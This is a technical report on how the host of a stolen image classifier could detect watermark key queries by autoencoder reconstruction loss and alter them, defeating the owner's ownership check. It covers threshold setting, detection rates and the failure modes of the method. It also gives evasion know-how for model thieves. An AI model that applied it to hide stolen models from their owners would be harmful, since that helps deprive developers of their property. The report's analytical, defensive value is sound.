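# Query Modification Attacks on Model Watermarks: Detecting Key Queries by Reconstruction Loss

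## Stolen models behind an API and how a watermark is checked

A watermark in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that a developer trains into the model to recognise copies of it later. For one family of watermarks, the developer picks a secret set of inputs, assigns each a label, often a wrong one, and trains the model to return those labels. If an online prediction service later gives the same unusual answers, it is very likely running a copy. The service can try to defeat this check through query modification, which means screening incoming queries and altering those that look unlike ordinary data before they reach the model. Namba and Sakuma (2019) introduced the attack in *Robust Watermarking of Neural Network with Exponential Weighting* and tested it on image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. The watermarks they attacked date from 2017 and 2018, and the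 models are small by the standards of 2026.

### Owner and host

Training a good classifier takes carefully labelled data, expensive hardware and several failed attempts at finding the right architecture, all of which a thief avoids by copying the finished weights. *Have You Stolen My Model?* (Hitaj and Mancini, 2018) describes several ways a model can be stolen: a customer resells it, an insider leaks it, or an attacker reconstructs it by querying the paid service. *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2021) adds a break-in at the developer's server. The thief can then sell predictions through an API (the programming interface through which customers send an input and receive an answer), usually at a lower price than the developer's.

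Query modification is for a thief who has the original weights, including the watermark. Rebuilding a model by querying it is a separate problem because it produces new weights. Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues (2019) found in *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks* that a model rebuilt this way can come close to the original's accuracy without carrying its watermark. In this report, the owner is the party that trained and watermarked the model, and the host is the party that serves the stolen copy.

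The owner can only send inputs and see the predictions that come back. Some watermarks are in the weights, but reading them requires access to the weights, and as Lee and colleagues point out, a host with something to hide will not grant that without litigation. The host, by contrast, holds the weights, receives every query, and controls everything that happens between query and answer. It also has a little data of the same kind as the model's training data.

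The host doesn't have the list of secret test inputs. Queries arrive without labels, so nothing attached to a test input distinguishes it from an ordinary query. Lee and colleagues distinguish a host that knows only that the model carries some watermark from one that knows the exact method for generating the test inputs, though not the inputs themselves. An owner should plan for the better-informed host, since the methods are published.

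An owner may have to search a large number of services for stolen copies, so Namba and Sakuma judge a watermark partly by how few queries a check needs. Checking also risks revealing the secret test inputs and their labels, which an adversary can then use to retrain the model and remove the watermark. The basic scheme in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) therefore relies on an honest third party, such as a judge, to keep the inputs and labels confidential.

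### From key samples to a claim of ownership

A key sample, or key, is a secret input together with the label that the owner assigned to it. When the owner sends the input to a service without its label, it becomes a key query. The match rate is the share of key queries that the service answers with the assigned label:

match rate = (key queries answered with the assigned label) ÷ (key queries sent)

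The owner claims the model if the match rate exceeds a threshold, which Namba and Sakuma set close to 1. The owner can send only a few keys in a check and hold back the rest.

Suppose the owner sends 20 key queries to a service that sorts images into ten classes. An unaltered copy of the model returns all 20 assigned labels, for a match rate of 1. An unrelated model that never saw the keys will still match some labels by luck. If the owner drew the labels at random, with every class equally likely, the chance of a match is 1 in 10 for each key, whichever class the model picks. So the unrelated model should match about 2 of the 20. The threshold has to lie between 2 and 20, and its exact place depends on how much damage to a real copy the owner wants to tolerate and how small a risk of false accusation a reviewer will accept.

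*DeepSigns* (Darvish Rouhani, Chen and Koushanfar, 2018) calculates how many matches are needed to claim ownership when keys are labelled randomly. With 20 keys and ten classes, it requires fewer than 13 mismatches, or at least 8 matches. By the binomial distribution, an unrelated model would get at least 8 matches about 0.04% of the time. It would get at least 7 about 0.24% of the time, which is too often for the required 99.9% confidence. On ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes, chance matches are so rare that the requirement drops to fewer than 19 mismatches, or at least 2 matches out of 20.

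When the keys' assigned labels are correct, an unrelated model may well match some of them. Le Merrer, Pérez and Trédan (2017), in *Adversarial frontier stitching for remote neural network watermarking*, use difficult images with their true labels and assume that an unrelated model has an even chance of getting each one right. With 20 keys, they claim ownership only if the suspect model makes fewer than 6 errors. Under their assumption, an unrelated model would get the required 15 or more right about 2% of the time.

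| Rule | Assumed chance that an unrelated model matches one key | Matches needed out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Namba and Sakuma, with the threshold at 0.9 for illustration | none stated | 19 |
| Le Merrer and colleagues | 1 in 2 | 15 |
| Darvish Rouhani and colleagues, 10 classes | 1 in 10 | 8 |
| Darvish Rouhani and colleagues, 1,000 classes | 1 in 1,000 | 2 |

If a host spoils half of the key queries, the match rate falls to 0.5. The ownership claim then fails under the upper two rules but still succeeds under the lower two. Each rule has to suit the way the owner chose the labels, so the rules are not freely interchangeable, but a reader still needs to know the threshold to interpret a report that an attack "broke" a watermark.

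Measured match rates are consistent with the luck calculation. Adi and colleagues built 100 keys from abstract images with randomly chosen labels. Their watermarked models matched all 100 labels, while unmarked models matched 7.0% when trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and 1.0% when trained on CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred classes. Embedding the keys barely changed accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, which was 93.4% without the watermark and 93.8% with it.

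A high match rate proves little, though, if the claimant could have picked the keys afterwards, because anyone can send odd pictures to a service, write down the answers and present them as a watermark. Adi and colleagues therefore have the owner publish a cryptographic commitment before any check. This is a record that reveals nothing about the keys and that the owner cannot later change.

### What the key samples look like

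Several of the keys that Namba and Sakuma tested come from *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking* (Molloy, Zhang and colleagues, 2018). One kind is an image with a logo or symbol added, such as a picture of a ship that the owner stamps with the word "test" and labels "airplane". Another kind is an image from an unrelated task. For example, the owner of a classifier of vehicles and animals might add a handwritten digit 1 to its training data, also labeled "airplane". Noise keys are ordinary images with random speckle added.

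Logo and noise keys rely on a pattern. The model learns to assign any image with the stamp to a chosen class, so the owner can make a new key by stamping another image. Teaching the model this rule takes many examples, and Namba and Sakuma used 40,478 on CIFAR-10. With other keys, the model memorises particular inputs, and 30 keys were enough for two of these families, adversarial examples and random-noise images. The abstract images of Adi and colleagues, such as a swirl of shapes labelled "automobile", are also memorised. Because the owner picks these images and their labels at random, a host that obtains some of the keys learns nothing about the others.

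Darvish Rouhani and colleagues invented random-noise keys, which are images made entirely of noise and given random labels. The owner keeps only images whose internal activations (the network's intermediate values) fall in regions that the training data rarely reach, so that memorising them disturbs ordinary predictions as little as possible. The owner starts with 20 times as many candidates as needed and, after a round of further training, keeps those that the marked model classifies as assigned but the original model did not.

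Le Merrer and colleagues start from adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an image with a small, calculated change that flips the model's answer while a person sees the same object as before. Their method shifts every pixel by a small fixed amount ε, in whichever direction raises the model's error:

x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

where x is the original image, J is the error that training tries to reduce, and ∇ₓJ is its gradient with respect to the pixels. Say the model now takes a frog for a deer. The owner labels the altered image "frog" and trains the model until it answers correctly. Half of the keys are of this sort. The other half are images that went through the same alteration without fooling the model, and they hold its decision boundaries roughly in place during the retraining. Namba and Sakuma object that this is the same procedure as adversarial training, which developers use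 to make models sturdier. A developer who has done that honestly could end up facing an ownership claim.

Most of these keys are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data. Ordinary photographs of ships and frogs practically never look like static or have "test" written across them. Lee and colleagues note that designers make key images different on purpose, and Shafieinejad and colleagues describe two separate populations of inputs, one that the model classifies correctly and one that it is trained to misclassify. The separation helps the owner, because odd inputs can have odd labels without much harm to accuracy, but it also gives the host a difference to look for. Adversarial keys are a partial exception, since each lies very close to a real image. Namba and Sakuma propose keys that avoid the problem altogether by using unaltered training images with wrong labels.

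### Changing the model or changing the query

In model modification, the host tries to erase the watermark from the weights by fine-tuning or pruning. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on whatever data the host has. Pruning sets the smallest weights to zero and then retrains briefly to recover the lost accuracy. In query modification, the host alters the input instead. If f is the watermarked model and x a query, the host returns f̃(x) under model modification and f(x̃) under query modification, where the tilde marks what the host has changed.

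The host's extra software sits in front of the model and leaves its weights unchanged, so the model itself still returns the assigned label when it receives the original key. Resistance to model modification is therefore no evidence of resistance to query modification. Darvish Rouhani and colleagues could still detect their watermark after pruning up to 90% of the parameters on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and up to 99% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The same watermark could still have a match rate near chance at an API that intercepts the keys.

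Hitaj and Mancini had already asked in 2018 whether a host could evade the check even if the watermark were impossible to remove, and they concluded that it could. Such evasion leaves the weights intact, which helps the owner, because a court that ordered the host to hand over the model would also get the watermark.

### What the host wants and what it has to work with

The host wants a low match rate and a service that customers will still pay for. To alter key queries without making them meaningless, Namba and Sakuma use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an input into a shorter description and then rebuilds the input from it. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers, and the description is too small to copy every image exactly. The network is trained to make its output as close to its input as possible, so if all the training images are ordinary,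 the description comes to hold the features that ordinary images share. A plain photograph of a ship comes back recognisable, but the word "test" written across it, which ordinary images lack, comes back faint or not at all. Namba and Sakuma trained an autoencoder on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and found that it removed or diluted the logos and symbols and weakened the added noise.

The host screens queries first and reconstructs only the suspicious ones, because running every query through the autoencoder would also make predictions less accurate on ordinary images, which make up nearly all of the traffic. How much accuracy a host would give up is a commercial decision and will vary. When Namba and Sakuma tested pruning, they allowed accuracy to fall by up to 10% from the unmarked model, which seems a lot for a paid service with competitors.

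They also limit the host's data. Their host holds 1% of the training images for MNIST (about 600), 5% for a set of German traffic signs (about 2,000), and 10% for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (about 5,000 each). They reason that a host with plentiful data could train a good model itself and would have no reason to steal one. The shares are smallest for digits and traffic signs because those tasks are easy enough to learn from little data. Adi and colleagues similarly concede in their definitions that an adversary with unlimited resources can always train from scratch, and that no watermark prevents this.

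Shafieinejad and colleagues dispute a similar argument from earlier watermarking work, that a thief capable of removing a watermark would have built its own model. They reply that collecting and labelling data can cost as much as training or more, so even a thief with plenty of computing power saves a good deal by stealing. Their objection applies with some force to query modification, because an autoencoder needs no labels. A host may lack the labelled images to train a competitive classifier but still have many unlabelled ones, since its customers constantly submit them. The 5,000 images in the CIFAR experiments are therefore better treated as a cautious estimate of the host's supply than as an upper limit.

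## Building a reconstruction detector and setting its threshold

A host can build a detector for key queries before the owner sends any, using only a few hundred or a few thousand ordinary images. It trains an autoencoder on some of the images, measures the reconstruction error on others, and sets a threshold that only a small share of those others exceed. It then treats any query with an error above the threshold as a suspected key query.

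### Training the autoencoder

Namba and Sakuma's autoencoder has six layers. The first three are convolutional, which means they slide small filters across the image and record where each local pattern occurs. Each halves the height and width, so a CIFAR image shrinks from 32 by 32 positions to 4 by 4. With 64 numbers at each position, the compressed description has 4 × 4 × 64 = 1,024 numbers, a third of the 3,072 in the original. The last three layers enlarge the description step by step into an image of the original size.

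The host trains this network on its small sample of ordinary images, from 600 for MNIST to 5,000 for each CIFAR set. None of these images were used to train the owner's model. Namba and Sakuma consider this more realistic than earlier tests of watermark removal, which let the attacker use the owner's training images. The host goes through its images 400 times in batches of 100. This takes 2,400 updates for MNIST and 20,000 for each CIFAR set, which is little computing for anyone who can run a prediction service.

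### From reconstruction loss to a flag

The detector gives each query a single score, the reconstruction loss:

loss(x) = ‖x − AE(x)‖₂²

Here x is the query image and AE(x) is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The host computes the loss by summing the squared differences between corresponding pixel values in the two images.

Squaring makes a large error in a small area count for more than a slight error everywhere. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the autoencoder reproduces each of the 3,072 numbers in an ordinary photograph with an error of 0.05. The loss is 3,072 × 0.05², or about 7.7. Now suppose the owner stamps a word over 60 pixels and the autoencoder fails to reproduce it, so the 180 numbers under the stamp are wrong by 0.5. Those numbers contribute 180 × 0.5² = 45, and the total rises to about 52. The stamp covers 6% of the picture and makes the loss nearly seven times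 as large. A faint stamp that leaves errors of only 0.1 would bring the total to about 9, which could easily be the loss for an ordinary photograph that is a little harder to reconstruct.

Ordinary images vary in how well they compress, so no loss value is suspicious in itself. The host has to look at the spread of losses on ordinary data and take a percentile of it as its threshold τ. It then flags a query x if

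loss(x) > τ

Namba and Sakuma take the 95th percentile and estimate it by 10-fold cross-validation. In the usual form of this method, the host would split its 5,000 CIFAR-10 images into ten groups of 500, train an autoencoder on nine groups and record the losses on the tenth. After ten rounds, each with a different group left out, it has 5,000 losses, and every one comes from an autoencoder that did not train on the image in question. The threshold is the value that 250 of the 5,000 losses exceed. For live queries, the host uses an autoencoder trained on all 5,000 images. (The summary of the procedure in their paper prints the test on the model's predictions twice and leaves out the loss test. This is evidently a slip, since their detection experiments use both.)

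A small sample gives an imprecise threshold. With 600 digits, only 30 lie above the 95th percentile, so sampling error alone could put the false flag rate (the share of ordinary queries that the host wrongly flags) between about 3% and 7%. With 5,000 images, the range narrows to roughly 4.4% to 5.6%.

### Why the threshold needs fresh images

An autoencoder trained for 400 epochs on the same 600 images will reconstruct those images better than new ones. If the host took its percentile from the training images, the threshold would be too low, and many more than 5% of its customers' queries would exceed it.

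Results from Lee and colleagues suggest how large this error can get. They trained a separate autoencoder for each class and set each threshold so that at most 0.1% of that autoencoder's training images exceeded it. On TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, an autoencoder might have only 25 training images. Because 0.1% of 25 is less than one image, the threshold is the highest loss in the training set. They tested the detector on equal numbers of keys and fresh ordinary images, where guessing would be right half the time. For one watermark, whose keys were images from an unrelated dataset, the detector was right only 39.4% of the time.

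That accuracy implies a minimum false flag rate. On a balanced test, accuracy is the average of the share of keys flagged and the share of ordinary images passed. The two shares add up to 78.8%, so the detector passed at most 78.8% of the ordinary images and wrongly flagged at least 21%. That is over 200 times the rate that Lee and colleagues had set on the training images. The overshoot was smaller for some other watermarks on the same dataset. For example, accuracy with adversarial keys was 93.5%, which implies a false flag rate of at most 13%. Lee and colleagues blame the weak TinyImageNet results on the shortage of training images. Testing the detector on fresh images would have revealed the effect of this shortage, though not fixed it, and the host could then have raised the threshold until the false flag rate was tolerable.

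Percentile thresholds on unseen data are still in use. In *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) study a related problem, in which an owner hires a provider to run a model and sends test queries to check that the provider has not tampered with it. A dishonest provider wants to recognise these queries but may not know which of five published methods produced them. For this case, Hoque and colleagues train one classifier per method and flag a query if any of the five scores exceeds its 99th percentile for genuine inputs. Each classifier wrongly flags about 1% of genuine inputs, so the five together wrongly flag at most about 5%.

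Each classifier is a random forest, a collection of decision trees trained on different random samples of the data. A genuine input's score comes only from the trees that did not train on it, which serves the same purpose as cross-validation. On average, the detector wrongly flagged 3.3% of genuine inputs. This is below 5%, probably because the same odd images trigger several classifiers. The detector flagged at least 90.8% of the test queries from each method, averaged over three current types of image classifier and three datasets. However, the provider in this study has an advantage over Namba and Sakuma's host because it can generate its own test queries to train on.

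Even a carefully set threshold keeps its intended false flag rate only while customers send images like those the host used to set it. Namba and Sakuma draw the host's sample from the same dataset as everything else, so it matches the customers' images nearly perfectly. A real service's customers might send photographs that are darker, busier or more tightly cropped, and the false flag rate would then rise. The host can correct this by taking the percentile from its live traffic, since a few dozen keys among 100,000 queries would hardly change it.

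### MagNet, the precursor

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) introduced the reconstruction detector to protect classifiers against adversarial examples. Earlier detectors learned from adversarial examples and did poorly on those made with other methods or settings. MagNet's detector learns only from ordinary images. The idea is that ordinary images occupy a small, structured region of the space of all possible images, and that the autoencoder's error on an input indicates roughly how far the input lies from that region. Training only on ordinary images also suits a host, which has no keys to learn from.

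Namba and Sakuma do not cite MagNet, but the two designs have the same parts: an autoencoder that cleans inputs, a detector based on its error, and another detector that compares the classifier's predictions before and after reconstruction. The designs differ in what they do with an input after screening it.

| | MagNet | Query modification |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | A developer protecting a classifier from attack | A host protecting a stolen copy from its owner |
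| Training images (MNIST / CIFAR-10) | 55,000 / 45,000 | 600 / 5,000 |
| False flags allowed for the loss detector (MNIST / CIFAR-10) | 0.1% / 0.5% | 5% / 5% |
| Inputs above the threshold | Rejected | Rebuilt by the autoencoder, then classified |
| Inputs below the threshold | Rebuilt by the autoencoder, then classified | Classified unchanged |

Meng sets the threshold using 5,000 validation images, separate from the training images. The limits on false positives are strict because MagNet rejects every image it flags, and Meng counts the rejection of an ordinary image as an error. Rejections and reconstruction together lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images from 90.6% to 86.8%, but on MNIST only from 99.4% to 99.1%. The CIFAR-10 drop helps explain why a host would rather leave most queries unmodified.

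In tests where the attacker did not know the autoencoder, MagNet flagged or correctly classified at least 76% of the adversarial CIFAR-10 images from each attack Meng tried, and at least 92% of the MNIST images. When Meng switched off the detectors and computed adversarial images against the autoencoder that cleaned the inputs, accuracy fell to nearly zero. An owner designing keys is in a similar position to the attackers in the first tests, because the owner will rarely know which autoencoder the host has trained.

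### How many keys the detector flags

Namba and Sakuma set the threshold at the 95th percentile and measured the share of each kind of key that exceeded it. The table gives these percentages for reconstruction loss alone. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic sign images. Two rows have no MNIST entry because MNIST images have no colour.

| Key type | MNIST | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
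| Word "test" in grey | 100 | 10 | 55 | 49 |
| Word "test" in blue | – | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Symbol | 100 | 6.3 | 52 | 53 |
| Grey heart | 100 | 4.7 | 9 | 12 |
| Red heart | – | 9 | 98 | 99 |
| Image from an unrelated task | 28 | 12 | 27 | 0 |
| Ordinary image with added noise | 49 | 51 | 100 | 100 |
| Adversarial example | 0 | 0 | 100 | 43 |
| Pure random noise | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The baseline for these detection rates is 5%, because about 5% of ordinary images also exceed the threshold. Flagging queries at random at that rate would catch 5% of the keys, so the detector does no better than chance on grey hearts on traffic signs, where it flags 4.7%.

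In 15 of the 34 combinations, the detector flags at least 95% of the keys, and in 10 it flags 12% or fewer. Only pure noise is easy to detect on every dataset. On the CIFAR photographs, the detector flags nearly all the red hearts but only about a tenth of the grey ones. The digits used as unrelated keys for CIFAR-100 all fall below the threshold, and the autoencoder rebuilds them more accurately than many of the photographs it trained on.

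The adversarial and pure-noise families have only 30 keys each, so the 43% for adversarial examples on CIFAR-100 is 13 keys. A result of 0 out of 30 would occur about one time in five even if the true rate were 5%, so the zeros for adversarial keys on MNIST and GTSRB show only that these keys are no more conspicuous than ordinary images. The zero for unrelated keys on CIFAR-100 can't be due to chance, because there are 6,742 of them.

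Detecting about half of the keys already helps the host. Suppose the owner sends 20 keys with the word "test" in grey to a CIFAR-10 service, and reconstruction stops every key the host flags from returning its assigned label. About 11 keys fail and 9 still return the assigned label. The match rate of 0.45 is too low to pass a verification threshold close to 1, but much higher than chance would normally produce. To lower it further, the host has to find the remaining keys another way, such as by comparing the model's predictions before and after reconstruction.

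The percentile rule works with any score that is higher for odd inputs. *DeepTracer* (2025), which presents a newer watermark, tests two general-purpose anomaly detectors on it. Local Outlier Factor flags inputs with unusually sparse surroundings, and Isolation Forest flags inputs that a few random splits of the data can separate from the rest. Neither flagged more than 38% of the keys, and the match rate stayed above 66% with the detectors in place. These keys differ from the ones in the table, so the result doesn't show whether reconstruction loss would have done better.

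### What the percentile trades

Lowering the threshold flags more keys but also more customers' queries. Namba and Sakuma leave the choice to the host, who can accept lower accuracy to miss fewer keys. They report detection only at the 95th percentile, so the effect of other settings is partly guesswork. The effect should be largest for key types with detection rates near 50%, such as the symbol on CIFAR-10, because a typical key of that type has a loss close to the threshold, and a small shift could change whether it is flagged.

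The effect on customers is easier to work out. Suppose that a service receives 100,000 queries and that 30 of them are keys. At the 95th percentile, the host wrongly flags 5% of the 99,970 ordinary queries, or about 5,000. Even if it also flags all 30 keys, they make up only 30 of about 5,030 flags, or 0.6%. In general, with K keys, N ordinary queries, detection rate d and false flag rate α:

share of flags that are keys = K·d ÷ (K·d + N·α)

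| Threshold percentile | Ordinary queries wrongly flagged | Keys as a share of flags, if the host flags all 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 90th | about 10,000 | 0.3% |
| 95th | about 5,000 | 0.6% |
| 99th | about 1,000 | 2.9% |
| 99.5th (MagNet's limit for CIFAR-10) | about 500 | 5.7% |
| 99.9th (MagNet's limit for MNIST) | about 100 | 23% |

Even at the strictest setting in the table, more than three-quarters of the flags are false. The last column also overstates how well the host does, because a stricter threshold will miss some keys.

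Tests with equal numbers of keys and ordinary images hide this problem. Lee and colleagues count a watermark as vulnerable when their detector reaches 85% accuracy on such a test, and they take high accuracy to mean that the host can suppress the watermark without making its service less accurate. But a detector that flags every key and 30% of ordinary images also scores 85%, and on real traffic it would flag about 30,000 of every 100,000 customer queries. Reviewers need the false flag rate as well as the accuracy to judge how a detector would affect a working service.

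### Altering flagged queries or refusing them

A host that only alters flagged queries can tolerate flags that are nearly all false, because it doesn't need to know which ones were keys. The autoencoder rebuilds the 5,000 ordinary images, the model classifies the rebuilt versions, and many of the answers will still be right. Even if all of them were wrong, accuracy across all traffic would fall by no more than 5 percentage points. A second detector with its own 5% allowance can raise that limit to 10 points. The largest loss that Namba and Sakuma measured with query modification was 7.3 points.

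A host that refuses flagged queries would turn away about 167 ordinary queries for every key it stopped. Customers notice a refusal much sooner than a slightly less accurate answer, and the same customers would probably be refused repeatedly, because some people's photographs are consistently harder to rebuild than others'. Refusing most of the keys while answering ordinary photographs would also give the owner good reason to think that the service screens its queries, although this does not prove that the model is stolen. To limit wrongful refusals to about 100 per 100,000 queries, the host would have to set the threshold at the 99.9th percentile and accept any keys it missed.

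Lee and colleagues suggest that the host could return a random label for each flagged query. This hides the screening but serves wrongly flagged clients almost as badly as a refusal. With ten classes, a random label is right one time in ten, so about 4,500 of the 5,000 wrongly flagged queries would get a wrong answer. Aramoon, Chen and Qu (2021), in *Don't Forget to Sign the Gradients!*, make a related objection to hosts that add noise to the probabilities they report. Such a host can't tell the owner from other clients, so all of them receive falsified numbers, and in fields such as medical diagnosis another system may depend on the exact values. Wrong flags do much less harm with the provider that Hoque and colleagues describe, which keeps a copy of the original model and uses it to answer flagged queries. A customer flagged by mistake still gets the original model's prediction.

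These odds are for single queries, because Namba and Sakuma's host screens each query separately. A host that counted flags per account would do far better against an owner who sent only key queries from one account. If an ordinary customer's queries each had an independent 5% chance of being flagged, the chance of 10 or more flags in 20 queries would be about one in 90 million. Real customers send similar pictures in a row, so their flags will cluster more, but an account with 20 flags in 20 queries would still stand out. Owners whose keys are detectable should therefore spread them over several accounts and mix them with ordinary images.

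## When reconstruction loss fails to separate keys from ordinary queries

A host that flags queries by their reconstruction loss relies on four assumptions:

- Key images lie outside the distribution of the model's training data.
- An autoencoder trained on ordinary images rebuilds ordinary images well and all others badly.
- The host's sample of ordinary images represents what customers send.
- The host can judge each query by itself.

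None of them holds in every case, and the one about what an autoencoder can rebuild has the most evidence against it.

### Keys close to the training data

Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, define an outlier as an input where the training data's probability density is at most some small value ρ. With ρ = 0, an outlier is an image that the data source would never produce. A picture of static is an outlier, and so, for practical purposes, is a traffic sign stamped with a grey heart. But the stamped sign is much closer to an ordinary image, which probably explains why Namba and Sakuma's detector did no better than chance on these signs. The assumption that keys are outliers fails completely when the keys are unaltered training images with wrong labels, because only the secret label is odd.

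### Odd images with low loss

Some images look nothing like the training data but still have low reconstruction loss, such as the handwritten 1s that Namba and Sakuma used as keys. A person could tell them from photographs at a glance, but reconstruction loss detected only 27% of them on CIFAR-10 and none on CIFAR-100.

Reconstruction loss adds up pixel errors regardless of what the image shows. A handwritten 1 is a single stroke on a flat black background, which is easy to reconstruct. Suppose the stroke covers 5% of the image, or 154 of its 3,072 numbers, and each of those has an error of 0.15, while the other 2,918 each have an error of 0.01. The loss is 154 × 0.15² + 2,918 × 0.01², or about 3.8. A photograph with an error of 0.05 throughout has a loss of 7.7. The digit's loss is about half the photograph's, even though the errors on the stroke are three times as large.

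Simplicity alone doesn't explain the CIFAR-10 result, where many digits were hard to reconstruct: 27% exceeded a loss threshold that only 5% of photographs exceed. Namba and Sakuma used the same digits and autoencoder design for both datasets, and they don't say why the results differ. CIFAR-100 covers a wider range of subjects, which may have produced a more general autoencoder or a higher threshold. The difference could also be partly due to chance. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, found that such failures depend on the random starting weights and on which images count as ordinary. Sometimes a failure disappeared after one pass through the training data and returned after the next.

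Bouman and Heskes give a small example of how an autoencoder can accurately rebuild a point far from all its training data. Suppose every ordinary data point has two equal coordinates, such as (0.2, 0.2) or (0.7, 0.7), and the autoencoder compresses each point to one number. It learns to store the point's position along the diagonal line. The point (0, 1) comes back as (0.5, 0.5), with a loss of 0.5, but (100, 100) comes back exactly, with a loss of zero, because the loss measures only how far a point is from the line, not how far along it. Bouman and Heskes prove this for linear autoencoders. They argue that networks with ReLU activation can behave the same way beyond the edge of their data, where no further units switch on or off.

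Bouman and Heskes then looked for such cases in images. They trained an autoencoder to compress images of the digits 4, 5 and 7 to two numbers each and rebuild them. They then searched the space of those numbers for images that it rebuilt almost perfectly. One resembled none of the three digits, and its loss was 0.014, while the lowest loss for any real training digit was 8.47. An autoencoder trained on 0s and 1s rebuilt a hybrid of the two with a loss of 0.022, against a minimum of 1.61 for real digits. Because the researchers searched for these images, the results show that such images exist but not how often an owner's key would be one.

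In other experiments, even some unoptimised outliers had low loss. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, left some digit classes out of an autoencoder's training data and found that some examples from those classes had lower loss than at least 48% of ordinary test digits. A host that flagged those examples by their loss would also flag nearly half its customers' queries. Yoon and colleagues trained an autoencoder on MNIST that could also reconstruct plain black images, characters from other alphabets and fragments of digits. It failed on a picture of a shirt, so it had not simply learned to copy its input.

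Yoon and colleagues explain that training lowers the loss on ordinary images but does nothing to keep it high on other inputs. Zhou (2022) gives a different explanation in *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*. According to Bouman and Heskes's summary, Zhou's explanation is that unusual inputs produce weaker activations inside the network than ordinary ones.

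A host can try to correct the problem with Yoon's normalised autoencoder, which generates images it rebuilds well and is trained to rebuild them worse while still improving on the real data. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) also aims to make the loss rise wherever training data are rare. So an owner whose keys pass a plain autoencoder can't assume they would pass every reconstruction detector.

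A simpler countermeasure is to flag unusually low losses too. A host could flag the top 2.5% and the bottom 2.5% of losses and keep its overall false flag rate at 5%. This would catch keys that are much easier to rebuild than nearly all photographs, though it would miss some of the high-loss keys that a one-sided threshold catches.

### Detection with diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. A host can use one as a detector by adding noise to a query, having the model remove it, and measuring how far the result is from the original. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) describes reconstruction as the main way researchers have used these models for detection, and methods that avoid it as more recent.

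In *DUO*, Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) measured how well reconstruction error alone separates different image collections. They report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen odd image has a higher reconstruction error than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the odd images usually have the lower error. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CelebA contains celebrity faces.

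| Ordinary images | Odd images | AUROC, reconstruction error alone |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.148 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.122 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.993 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.558 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.524 |

A model trained on CIFAR photographs usually reconstructs house numbers better than new CIFAR photographs, so a threshold on high loss would catch very few of the house numbers. When the datasets are swapped, the same score separates them almost perfectly. The images do contain enough information to tell the two sets apart, since Yoon and colleagues note that a classifier trained on both separates them perfectly. But a host has no keys to train such a classifier on, unless it can guess how the owner made them.

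Javid and colleagues explain the reversal by splitting the difference in average error into two parts:

average error on odd images − average error on ordinary images = (E_odd − E_ord) + M

E_odd is the error that an ideal denoiser trained on the odd images would make on them, and E_ord is the same for the ordinary images. M is the extra error from using the ordinary images' denoiser on the odd images, and it is never negative. Suppose E_ord is 10 and E_odd is 4, a difference of 6. On the two reversed CIFAR pairs, M offset only 18% to 51% of this difference. In this example, M would add 1.1 to 3.1, so the odd images would have an error of 5.1 to 7.1, still well below the ordinary images' 10.

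Better training doesn't remove the problem, because the equation already describes ideal denoisers. Similar reasoning applies to an ordinary autoencoder. Its average loss on digits can't be lower than that of the best possible autoencoder of the same design for digits, but if digits are easy enough to reconstruct, both losses can be lower than the loss on photographs.

Whether the scores reverse depends on the detector as well as the images. In Javid's comparison, DDPM-OOD, an earlier diffusion detector that also uses reconstruction, scored 0.944 on CIFAR-10 against house numbers, but 0.208 on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 pixels against the same house numbers. DUO adds a second signal, which is how sensitive the model's internal features are to small changes in the input. With both signals, it scored 0.986 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers and 0.839 for CIFAR-100.

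Speed and data limit what a host could do with these methods. On one A100 GPU, DDPM-OOD took 3.62 seconds per image and DUO took 0.28 seconds. Screening 100,000 queries one after another would take about four days with DDPM-OOD and eight hours with DUO. Javid and colleagues also acknowledge that DUO needs a diffusion model trained on ordinary data, which is difficult when such data are scarce. They used models trained on the standard training sets, with 50,000 images for each CIFAR dataset, while Namba and Sakuma's host has 5,000 images.

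Reconstruction error remains in use despite these results. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning from recorded data, where the inputs are an agent's states and actions. It flags inputs whose error exceeds a chosen percentile and claims that measuring the error at several noise levels makes detection more robust. Javid's reconstruction score also combines several noise levels, but this does not prevent reversal on images. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors in the same field, includes an autoencoder but warns that its reconstruction error is not a calibrated probability that an input is abnormal.

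### Ordinary queries with high loss and changing traffic

The detector also mistakes an honest customer's query for a key when the image is hard to reconstruct. Foliage, gravel and printed text contain more fine detail than a compressed representation can hold, and a photograph with the date printed in the corner even resembles a logo key. Such images will exceed the threshold far more often than 5% of the time.

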